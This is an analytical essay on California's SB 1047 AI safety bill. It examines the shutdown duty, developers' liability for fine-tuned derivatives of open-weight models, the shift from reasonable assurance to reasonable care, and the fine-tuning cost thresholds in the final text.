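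Most fine-tuning falls very far below the line. The Assembly committee took GPT-4 as its example. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI also said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples. Suppose a developer trains a model on the same amount of text with 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a stranger fine-tunes it on 100 samples of 2,048 tokens, or 204,800 tokens in all. If each token takes about as much computation as it did in the original training, the stranger needs roughly

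10^26 × 204,800 / (13 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 operations.

The threshold is nearly 20 million times higher, so the stranger could repeat the training thousands of times with different data, and the original developer would still be responsible for every version.

As with Dolphin, such cheap training may change a model's answers without adding a dangerous skill. But the committee observed that, under the threshold, the original developer was responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model that others had given nearly a third more training, and it was "not clear that this is possible". "Guaranteeing" overstated the duty, which was to provide reasonable assurance, but the committee's concern was sound.

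Lowering the threshold would have relieved developers who release weights of some responsibility, but it would not have done much for safety. Hobbyists newly classed as developers would have had to write a protocol for a trivial change, while someone planning an attack would have ignored the law. The original developer is often the only party both able and willing to take precautions. That is a good reason to give it some responsibility for derivatives below the threshold, but it does not show that the developer can predict how those derivatives will behave.

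### The shutdown duty

The February bill also required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any covered model without a positive safety determination. A full shutdown meant stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession "of a person". Since "person" covered practically every individual and organisation, the bill, read literally, required the developer to be able to stop copies anywhere in the world, which no developer can do after releasing the weights. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), analysing the March version, called the required capability a "kill switch".

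Mowshowitz believed that the bill had never meant to make developers responsible for shutting down other people's copies, and Wiener took the same position. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that he promised in an interview to add an amendment clarifying that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession. The version of 5 June accordingly limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. This was a roundabout description of an open licence, which anyone may accept without asking, and the Chamber of Commerce objected that it was needlessly hard to interpret.

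Later in June the Assembly committee tried to simplify the definition. A full shutdown now meant stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch. A developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran the model instead of the model itself. But the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, not to covered models.

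Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that the duty covered only models "within the control of the developer". The firm replied on 2 August that this was inaccurate, because the duty applied to all covered models and the control limit applied only to derivatives. Wiener had the better reading, because the bill defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. The duty therefore covered a copy on a stranger's computer only if the developer controlled it. Still, a developer facing large penalties could reasonably want this stated outright rather than left to be inferred from two definitions.

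On 11 August, Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, assured Representative Zoe Lofgren that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, for example through open release. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that other developers would be unlikely to build on models that could be disabled. Her concern is fair for a hosted model, which its owner can withdraw at any time, but it does not apply to weights that someone has already downloaded.

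After the August amendments, the text that the California Legislature passed applied "full shutdown" to a covered model "controlled by a developer" and to derivatives under a developer's control. The definition required all the listed operations to stop, where the June version had said "any". Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The amendments removed the provisions that expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model. Nathan Calvin explained this change on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024).

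Mowshowitz had already written in June that the exception for released copies undermined the purpose of the shutdown duty, because nobody can shut down an open model and that was the danger the duty addressed. He was right about the effect, but the only alternative was to forbid open release of any model that might need a shutdown.

### Assurance about models that did not yet exist

Under the June text, a developer that released its model's weights would have needed a justified belief about every copy, every combination with other software, and every fine-tune below 3 × 10^25 operations, even though it would never see them. It would have had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modification, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. A senior officer would have had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the penalty for a first violation could have reached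 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour.

A releaser could have formed such a belief about a weak model. If experts with ample time and money fine-tune a model for biological or cyber attacks and the result is still far from useful, that is good evidence that people with fewer resources will fail too. The wider the gap between what the experts achieved and what an attack would require, the less it matters that they could not try everything. The early drafts had exempted models that scored below others already known to be harmless, which rests on similar reasoning.

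The same tests would have been far less reassuring for a model close to a dangerous level of skill. The developer of a hosted model could have pointed to its monitoring and its ability to withdraw access, but a developer releasing weights would have had to rely on safeguards that others could remove, or on a guess that nobody would find a better way to train the model than its own experts had. If neither gave it high confidence, it would have had to withhold the weights.

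## May to August 2024: the objection that no one can vouch for derivatives

While Senator Wiener was rewriting SB 1047, open-source advocates, investors and trade groups objected that a developer that releases a model cannot vouch for what other people do with it. Some based this on the difficulty of prediction or on cheap fine-tuning, and others on the fair division of responsibility or the wording of the bill. Some of these reasons apply only to a guarantee, which no version of the bill required, while others would be a problem for a developer under almost any standard.

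The text also kept changing while they were criticising it. The May version included an optional exemption, but the June version required every developer of a covered model to provide reasonable assurance. LegiScan lists another amendment on 3 July and then none until 19 August, so the letters of early August addressed the July text.

### Whether anyone can foresee every use

After the state Senate passed the bill in May, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) warned in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that it could make developers liable if someone used their models to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. He wrote that it was "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure" that this would not happen. Researchers at Caltech called the task "virtually impossible" in a letter that Brookings quotes. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation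 out of CA* that developers would have to "imagine every conceivable negative outcome". R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) also published, objected that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused".

These objections are valid against a guarantee, but the coalition was describing an exemption that was optional. A developer that could not claim it could still train and release a model under a safety protocol. The coalition's letter mentions the bill's $100 million cost threshold, which was in the June text, and that text expressly stated that certainty was not required. According to Brookings, this disclaimer was also in the bill when the Caltech letter came out. Critics who wrote in May had more excuse because the disclaimer did not yet exist, though the wording at the time, "reasonably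 exclude", hardly required certainty either.

The bill also did not require developers to "predict every possible use of their model", as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford said it would, because it covered only critical harms. A developer had to consider a few routes to mass casualties or enormous damage, but could ignore the possibility that someone would use its model to write spam or cheat in an exam.

In May, Wiener answered such fears in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that developers had to take reasonable steps to "mitigate (not eliminate)" the risk of catastrophe, because reducing it to zero would be impossible. But he overstated the reassurance when he told developers they would be "in the clear" if their tests showed no signs of extremely hazardous capabilities, because the bill also required them to allow for a margin of safety and for later modification.

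Ng made a stronger argument in a later essay, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). The bill would require a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might reasonably cause or enable. Ng asked how a team of developers could do this when even leading researchers were unsure. Wiener had already answered the perjury point on 1 July, in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), addressed to the startup accelerator Y Combinator and to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He wrote that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that an incorrect prediction about a model is not a lie. Andreessen Horowitz replied, fairly, that officers would still have to choose which risks to list and how to describe them, and that their lawyers would tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates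 less informative.

Uncertainty among experts makes it harder to provide reasonable assurance than to avoid perjury. An officer can honestly certify that the company does not know how dangerous its model is, but that company does not have reasonable assurance. If leading researchers could not tell what harms a powerful model might enable, its developer could not have met the standard, however hard it tried. Ng treated this uncertainty as a reason to reject the bill, but it is also a reason to hesitate before publishing weights that nobody can recall, unless there are independent grounds for thinking the unknown risk is small.

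### Predicting one derivative and estimating the risk of them all

A car insurer cannot predict which of its customers will crash, but it can estimate how many will. Similarly, a developer does not need to describe every derivative of its model in order to judge whether releasing the model is too dangerous. Suppose that 10,000 groups modify a released model, and that each group has a probability of at most p of causing a critical harm. Then

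P(at least one critical harm) ≤ 10,000 × p

This holds even if the groups copy each other's methods. If p is one in ten million, the chance of any critical harm is at most one in a thousand, and the developer can know this without knowing what any particular group will build.

It is hard to estimate p. An insurer has records of past accidents, but in 2024 there was no record of catastrophes caused with open models. Evidence that thousands of derivatives were harmless would not help much, because the danger comes mainly from the few people who are trying to cause harm. The developer has to ask what a capable attacker could achieve with the best derivative they could make, and what other obstacles they would face, such as obtaining a pathogen. Its own experts can study the first question by trying to build such a derivative.

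Their answer could still be badly wrong, and the same mistake would affect every group. If someone publishes a better way to fine-tune the model for attacks, p rises for all the groups that might use it. In the example, if the estimate of p is 100 times too low, the risk is up to one in ten instead of one in a thousand. An insurer's errors are usually much smaller, because one customer's crash does not make other customers more likely to crash.

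The critics were right that nobody can predict individual derivatives, but it may still be possible to estimate the risk of releasing a model. Whether a developer can give reasonable assurance depends on how uncertain that estimate is, but it could not give a guarantee even with a good estimate.

### How little training it takes

Howard's essay of 17 June was about how little training strangers need to change a model. His example was Dolphin, the derivative of Qwen 2 72B that contradicted Beijing's official positions after further training that took about 0.03% of the original training time. If training time is a fair measure of computation, Dolphin's makers could have used about 800 times as much and stayed below the 25% threshold then in the bill. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible.

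Dolphin is an unclear example of people undoing a developer's political tuning, because its makers seem to have skipped that tuning. The answers that followed Beijing's line came from Qwen 2 Instruct, which its developer had trained further to answer questions. Howard explains later in the essay that Dolphin's makers started from the base model, which predicts the next word and has not had that further training. Other evidence shows that people can undo such tuning too. Ng wrote that there was no known defence, in open models, against fine-tuning that removes a model's training to refuse harmful requests. According to Brookings, removing the safeguards from leading open models takes less than $2.50 and 45 minutes of work.

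A releaser therefore cannot base its assurance on the model's refusals, but it may still be able to base it on the model's lack of ability. Dolphin's facts about Xinjiang presumably came from the data Qwen's developer used to train the base model, so the extra training mainly changed which facts appeared in the answers. By contrast, if a model has never learned how to make a nerve agent, someone would have to teach it. The June text required tests to take account of later modification, so a developer that tested only the version of its model that refuses would not have met the requirement.

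Wiener's main response was a promise, reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, to clarify that open-source developers were not liable after substantial fine-tuning. Opponents feared that companies such as Meta would otherwise stop releasing models that startups depended on. But the promise did not help with a derivative like Dolphin, because its fine-tuning was far from substantial.

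Wiener's May letter also said that a developer would have to install "reasonable safeguards" if it found an extremely hazardous capability. Howard replied that a developer can install safeguards in a system it runs, but has no equivalent way to protect a model. This is true of filters and monitoring, and largely true of refusals. If tests showed that a model intended for open release could help cause a catastrophe, the developer would probably have had to keep the weights private to meet Wiener's requirement.

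This objection seriously weakens a reasonable assurance standard when the assurance depends on safeguards that others can remove, but it does not show that the developer should owe no care. Everyone in the dispute knew that people would fine-tune released models, and a reasonable person takes account of what they know before releasing something.

### Who should answer for misuse

The trade association SIIA (2024) complained in May that the bill ignored the "AI value chain", the series of companies between a model's developer and its final users. It said developers might be liable for uses they had no control over. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argued that liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm.

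Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face put the argument more carefully in a joint letter on 8 August (Mozilla 2024). Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts them. They accepted that safety is a shared responsibility, but wanted the law to divide it according to each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. They wrote that the developer of a word processor cannot reasonably provide assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. They also argued that the authorities should not expect developers to control the users of general-purpose tools, because this would damage users' privacy. They objected especially to the requirement to identify tests that would be "sufficient" to provide assurance about derivatives.

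The word processor is a fair comparison for most uses of a language model, but a poor one for critical harms. A kidnapper without a word processor can write a ransom note by hand. The bill covered harms on the scale of mass casualties, and it excluded those caused by information that was already publicly accessible. An AI developer can also investigate whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, while the maker of a word processor has no useful way to test for future ransom notes.

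The bill also required less control over users than some critics suggested. In his second essay, Ng quoted a duty to prevent misuse and unsafe modification of "the covered model and all covered model derivatives", followed by an ellipsis. In the text printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the next words were "controlled by the developer", so that duty did not cover copies held by others. Ng still had grounds for concern, because a separate clause that did not mention control required reasonable safeguards, before release, against critical harm from derivatives.

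Two other clauses in the committee's text were poorly suited to open release. One required developers to ensure that people could trace the actions of derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, back to them. Ben Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, later compared this with asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write, although the clause required it only "to the extent reasonably possible". The other required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them. A releaser could carry out the review but could do nothing about copies already downloaded, so here Mozilla's principle was a good reason to change the bill.

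The same principle supports a strong duty before release, because that is when the developer can still test the model, change it or keep it private.

Wiener added in May that developers' responsibility predated the bill, since the Civil Code already required them to take reasonable care and injured people could already sue them. He had personally rejected automatic liability for damage, and only the Attorney General could bring a case under the bill. In his July letter, he claimed that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected testing or precautions and a catastrophe followed. This understated developers' exposure because, according to Brookings, until the August amendments the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred.

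Andreessen Horowitz disputed that existing liability was so broad. It argued that contracts govern most uses of software and often prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses. That matters when a business customer loses money because a program fails, but it has little bearing on people injured in an attack, who have no contract with the developer and have suffered more than a financial loss.

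The argument that users alone should answer for misuse of AI would, if accepted, rule out developers' duty of reasonable care as well as a requirement of reasonable assurance. New York's highest court accepted a related argument from gun makers when it held that they owed no duty to people shot by strangers, so it never reached the question of reasonable care. Mozilla's more moderate version allows for a duty when a model is released but disputes what that duty should require.

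### Regulating deployment instead of release

Howard proposed avoiding the problem by regulating the deployment of models, including deployment inside the developer's own company, instead of their release. He defined releasing a model as giving someone else its weights and code, and deploying it as running it as part of a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A model, he argued, is a list of numbers that cannot hurt anyone until someone deploys it. He suggested replacing "model" with "system" in the bill and applying the threshold to the combined computation of all the models in a system. Whoever ran the system could then test it as a whole, monitor its inputs and outputs, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal against its decisions.

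Ng made a similar distinction between technologies and applications. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. No one can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and he thought the same was true of AI models and their applications.

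The motor example is a good argument against strict liability, which Wiener had already rejected. It is less persuasive against a duty to check for a few extreme dangers. A motor adds little to a bomb-maker's abilities, and the bomb-maker can easily buy another one. But if a company invented a motor that made guided bombs far easier to build, it would be reasonable to expect the company to think about this before selling the motor to everyone.

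Howard's proposal works best when a known organisation deploys the system and wants to obey the law. One of his examples was Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly cut the welfare payments of thousands of Australians. A government department can test such a system and offer appeals, which someone planning a massacre will not do. Howard acknowledged that others could always remove the safeguards in open-source software, and that regulation "can only define legal and illegal behaviors". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that US federal law already prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks. These laws may deter some attackers, but they do not stop a determined one from using a model that is already public. After an attack, the attacker may be dead, abroad or unable to compensate the victims.

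He also compared AI models with printing, computers and encryption, which authorities had tried to restrict and which turned out to be highly beneficial. Those cases are a reason to guard against exaggerated fears. They do not show how to treat a model with a proven ability to help with a biological attack, since governments also restrict dangerous pathogens and explosives that have legitimate uses.

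The bill's definitions caused further confusion. Howard suspected that they did not cover base models, because a base model only predicts missing words, while the bill referred to machines whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". He later added a note saying the Assembly committee had told him the definition was originally meant for systems. But the committee's June text prohibited making a model available, as well as using it, if the risk was unreasonable, so the bill clearly covered release and not only deployment.

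Changing the standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care could not satisfy Howard or Ng on this point, because they objected to placing any such duty on the releaser. Their position is coherent, but it is weakest for the catastrophic crimes that SB 1047 was written to prevent.

### Vague standards and an advantage for closed models

In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was too vague to follow. It objected that the bill barely defined reasonable assurance and that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply. It said courts might eventually clarify the law, but the uncertainty would deter developers in the meantime. The firm added that a vague law can be unconstitutional, particularly if it carries criminal penalties. Mozilla and its co-signatories also called the definition of reasonable assurance "open-ended" and asked the legislature to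 improve it with help from the open-source, academic and business communities.

Ng worried that a developer could take precautions it sincerely considered reasonable, and a prosecutor could still persuade a jury years later that they had been inadequate. Under negligence law, juries are supposed to judge a decision by what a reasonable person could have known at the time, but Ng had a point, because jurors who have just heard about a disaster may find this hard.

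The June text of the bill partly answered the objection, though neither side made much of this. It required the Frontier Model Division, a state agency the bill would create, to draft jury instructions for cases against developers. The factors for those instructions, as printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, included how rigorous and detailed the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and whether the developer had followed it. They also included how carefully the developer had investigated the risks, as far as the state of the art allowed. These factors concern the developer's conduct and knowledge, which is further evidence that the bill did not require a guarantee. But the state's Judicial Council was free to reject the instructions, and nobody could say in 2024 what level of rigour would be enough.

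Wiener admitted that the language could be better and, in his July letter, asked his critics for alternatives. He had argued in May that the bill was still much clearer than existing law, under which the duty of reasonable care was "extremely broad and vague". That defence became awkward in August, when an amendment put reasonable care into the bill. Most of the vagueness objection applies to both the old standard and the new one, since each depends on what is reasonable. Reasonable care at least has a long line of court decisions behind it, as Brookings observed.

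Andreessen Horowitz also accused Wiener of favouring closed models. He had pointed to a seat for the open-source community on the agency's board, a special advisory committee, and the exclusion of released copies from the shutdown duty. The firm replied that the committee's guidelines could only add burdens. Courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, it argued, so an open developer that departed from them might be sued. Such a lawsuit was unlikely under the June text, which limited the guidelines on model evaluation to open models that could not cause or enable critical harms.

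The bill did indirectly favour closed models, because it applied the same test to everyone, although developers who release their weights lack the controls of a company that hosts its model. Howard noted that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which released few or no significant language models, had nothing to lose from rules on release. If released copies are harder to make safe, some difference in burden is justified, but how much depends partly on what the public would lose if developers kept their weights private.

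The R Street coalition predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out, and said that open models had been essential to research on safety and on how AI systems work internally. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that open source and open science had produced most of the discoveries behind modern AI, and warned that the bill could have a "pernicious impact" on American competitiveness (quoted in CalChamber, 2024).

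Such benefits can make a larger risk worth taking, and the bill made some allowance for them by prohibiting only unreasonable risks. But they are not evidence of how large the risk is, so under the reasonable assurance standard, the developer of a very useful open model would still have needed good grounds for believing that the danger from its derivatives was acceptable.

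## August 2024: what the change to reasonable care altered in the bill

On 15 August 2024 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with many amendments, one of which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024), legislators wanted to accommodate the open-source community. The amendments made the bill easier on developers who release weights, but the new standard was only part of the reason. Several duties had already required only what was reasonable, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk stayed in the bill.

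### Anthropic's proposal and the sponsors' reason

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written to the committee's chair on 23 July that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue a company because its tests did not provide reasonable assurance, even if nobody had been harmed. It thought this was premature because best practice was still being researched, and admitted that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product. It wanted companies to write their own protocols and the state to hold them responsible after a catastrophe. The quality of a company's protocol would help decide whether it had taken reasonable care.

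Anthropic also argued in the letter that AI developers should have a duty to guard against other people's misuse of their models. Courts do not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. But developers can in principle train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic said they should investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. The argument about refusals is weaker for released weights, but a developer can still investigate before release and decide not to publish them.

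Calvin gave a simpler reason for the new standard in his overview of the amendments for one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm, so the bill adopted the most common standard in existing liability law. This largely conceded the critics' point about foresight. Anthropic got some of its other requests. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

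### The duties to plan, test and protect

The main duties are in section 22603 of the text that the California Legislature passed. The table compares them with the June text printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Duty | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, (a)(3)(A) | Following it provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model or derivative that poses an unreasonable risk | It lists precautions that amount to reasonable care to avoid producing one |
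| Tests, (a)(3)(C) | Tests and results sufficient for reasonable assurance about the model and its derivatives | A procedure that takes reasonable care to find out whether they pose an unreasonable risk |
| Other precautions, (a)(8) | Implement other reasonable measures | Take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures |
| Safeguards before release, (b)(3) | Implement reasonable safeguards | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards |
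| Attribution, (b)(4) | Ensure it as far as reasonably possible | Take reasonable care to ensure it as far as reasonably possible |
| Release, (c) | Prohibited if there is an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "can" cause or enable a critical harm | Prohibited if there is an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or materially enable one |

The change to reasonable care affected the protocol and the tests most. A diligent developer could no longer fail just because nobody knew enough to be confident about the resulting models.

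Mozilla and its co-signatories had objected to the requirement to identify tests "sufficient" for assurance about derivatives, and the final text dropped the word. A developer now had to investigate carefully whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that found such a risk could still satisfy this clause, but it could not release the model.

The protocol still had to describe how the tests assessed later modification by outside parties. The testing procedure could take safeguards into account "as appropriate", but a developer that released its weights could hardly rely on a safeguard that its own experts had just removed.

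The June text had also required developers, before training began, to describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Anthropic complained that training can take months and that nobody could specify every test so early. The final text instead required developers to record the tests they had run, and the results, before release.

By contrast, the duties to install safeguards and take other precautions barely changed, since the June text already required only "reasonable" ones. The final text slightly widened the wording of the safeguard duty from models "causing" a critical harm to those "materially enabling" one as well, which is the usual concern when a person uses a model to plan an attack. The addition may only have clarified the duty, because the June definition of critical harm already included harms that a model enabled.

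A developer that releases model weights might build a hidden identifying pattern into the model's output to make its actions traceable. If the developer had made a reasonable effort, it would not have broken the attribution duty merely because someone later removed the pattern. Mowshowitz likewise concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that the clause did not require perfect attribution.

The final text also kept the yearly review of safeguards but dropped the review's aim of ensuring that users could not remove or bypass them, a goal that no developer that released its weights could have met.

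### Judging whether a developer took care

The August amendments abolished the agency that was to draft jury instructions and put a list of considerations into the bill itself. Under section 22606(b), four things were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol
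- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of "comparably powerful models"
- how well and how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

All four factors concerned what the developer did, not whether a catastrophe followed. They were not conclusive, so a court could have found that the best protocol in the industry was still careless, or that a below-average one was good enough.

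Comparing developers became practical because the August amendments also required them to publish their protocols, with redactions for secrets and public safety. Anthropic had suggested that published protocols would document what companies believed to be a reasonable standard of care. But the bill grouped developers for comparison by the power of their models, regardless of how they distributed them. The Attorney General might therefore have called an open developer's protocol inferior because it lacked the monitoring and account closures that a developer hosting its model could include. The open developer would have wanted to be compared with other open developers, which would be fairer but could set a low standard if they were all lax.

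The list omitted the burden of a precaution and the benefits of the model, both of which matter in ordinary negligence law. A court could probably have considered them anyway, because the list was not exclusive, and Mowshowitz read reasonable care as a balance of costs and benefits. A developer that released its weights would have depended on the court doing so, because the public value of open models is one of its best arguments.

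An auditor might have judged whether a developer took reasonable care before any jury did. The bill required developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2026, and Anthropic pointed out in its August letter that these auditors would check compliance with every requirement, including the ones to take reasonable care. Anthropic worried that the audits could bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred.

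### Materially enabling a harm

The June text covered critical harms that a model "caused or enabled", and the August amendments added "materially" before "enabled". The bill did not define "materially". Mowshowitz took it to mean a significant contribution that made a difference to the outcome. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning the attacker would not have caused the harm without it. In Calvin's example, a criminal turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be responsible, because its model did not help.

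The final text also excluded harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. This restored much of the comparison with a world without the model, which the Assembly committee had deleted in June. A developer that released a model could again defend itself by showing that the model added little risk.

The but-for test produces an odd result when several similar models are available. Suppose two developers release equally capable models and an attacker uses one of them. Neither release was a but-for cause, because the attacker could have used the other model. If "materially" meant only a significant contribution, the developer whose model the attacker used would be responsible. The bill's wording allows either interpretation.

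The exclusion for public information suggests that the legislature did not want developers to excuse each other in this way. The June text excluded harms from information that was otherwise publicly accessible. The final text excluded them only if an ordinary person could obtain the information reasonably easily from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives, so a developer could not cite a rival's covered model as the public source. Calvin added that the bill would still apply if someone released a bioweapon assembled through an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, even though the papers were public. The final bill was stricter than the June text on this point but more lenient on cyberattacks, since the model had to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it.

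In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued on 23 August, a business coalition still claimed that developers would be liable for any harm from a model built on theirs, whatever third parties had done. That no longer described the bill fairly, if it ever had. The coalition gave a more convincing example, in which someone fine-tunes a model on data about chemical or biological weapons that the original developer never used. The developer's responsibility would then depend on how much of the new ability came from the original training, and experts could easily disagree about that.

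### The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk

Section 22603(c), the ban on release, does not mention reasonable care, so it did not become a standard of conduct. The four considerations applied only to whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo were right about this clause when they wrote to the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August that the amended bill still restricted the open release of sufficiently capable derivatives (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

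Suppose a developer's experts discover that a few weeks of fine-tuning would make its model a real help to someone building a biological weapon. They test every safeguard known to specialists and are able to remove them all. The developer has been careful so far, but it is not allowed to publish the weights. Reasonable care would very probably also rule out publication, because a reasonable person would not publish such a model.

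The ban matters more if a careful developer misjudges the risk. A developer might test thoroughly, find nothing, and publish the weights, only for someone to discover a cheap way to make the model dangerous a year later. On one reading, the danger was there all along, so the developer broke the law without being at fault, which would be close to strict liability. On another reading, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the evidence available at the time, so the developer did nothing wrong.

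The second reading is more natural, since people usually call a risk unreasonable when taking it was unreasonable. The sponsors apparently agreed. Their explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, tells developers that they can open-source a covered model if they conduct safety tests and reach a reasonable determination. But section 22603(c) refers to whether the risk exists and does not mention the developer's determination. A developer's lawyers would have wanted the explainer's wording in the bill.

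The ban became somewhat narrower between June and the final text. The risk that a model "can" enable a critical harm depends mainly on the model's abilities, while the risk that it "will" do so also depends on how many people would want to use those abilities and could overcome the other obstacles to an attack.

### Copies that the developer did not control

Some duties applied only to the original model and to derivatives "controlled by the developer". These included protecting models against theft and misuse, being able to shut them down, and reporting safety incidents. For the duties of care, which covered the protocol, tests, safeguards, attribution measures and the ban on release, the developer had to take account of derivatives in anyone's hands. This division mostly matches what a developer can do.

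The bill's reporting duty was narrower than its definition of a safety incident. The definition included malicious use of a derivative's weights, but developers had to report an incident only if it affected the covered model or a derivative they controlled. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative. A developer that released weights and then learned that someone was preparing an attack with a downloaded copy therefore seems to have had no duty to tell the Attorney General, even though it could have reported this without controlling the copy.

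The bill would also have required developers to keep their protocols and test records for as long as a model was available to the public, plus five years, and to submit a statement of compliance every year while it remained available. If copies on other people's websites counted, these duties might never have ended for an open model. Developers also could not have used a licence to pass their liability on to users, because section 22606(c) would have made such terms void.

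### Enforcement before and after harm

Under the August amendments, the Attorney General could seek civil penalties for a developer's breach of its safety duties only if the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, though damages after a catastrophe could be far higher.

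The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before any harm occurred. Anthropic thought this still left room for overreach. Calvin replied in effect that courts grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury, which is a high bar. The release of a truly dangerous model might well meet it, because the release is irreversible.

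But to keep the weights from spreading, an injunction would have had to come before the upload, and the bill gave the state little warning. The developer would have sent the Attorney General its protocol before training, kept its test results in its own files, and had until 30 days after release to submit its risk assessment. Unless an employee reported the danger under the bill's whistleblower protections, the state might have learned of it only after thousands of people had the weights. The same delay would matter less for a hosted model, which a court could order the developer to withdraw.

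### The $10 million line

The August amendments added a $10 million cost threshold to the existing fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, to protect people who build on open models. Calvin explained that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with less than $10 million of computing power would not be a developer and would have no obligations, and that no state agency could change this. Anthropic had suggested a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, which would have been $100 million for a billion-dollar model.

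Under section 22602(f)(3) of the bill, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, this definition does not cover a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000, so it does not support Mowshowitz's natural conclusion that the original developer remained responsible for cheaper fine-tunes.

Taken literally, the definition would have covered almost nothing. The bill's thresholds for original training, 10^26 operations and $100 million, imply a price of about $1 for every 10^18 operations. At that price,

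$10 million buys 10^25 operations, and 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million.

Only fine-tuning between those two amounts would have produced a derivative. If the price fell to a third of that level, no fine-tuned copy could have been a derivative. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. The cheap fine-tuning that removes an open model's safeguards would have fallen far below the lower amount.

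The wording looks like a drafting mistake. The same phrase about cost makes sense in the definition of a covered model, and someone probably copied it from there into the definition of a derivative. The wording was already in the version of 22 August, which LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) reproduces. Law firms summarised the definition in incompatible ways. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the literal wording without comment. Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, also included the $10 million but gave the maximum number of operations as a minimum. Pillsbury counted any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative, regardless of cost.

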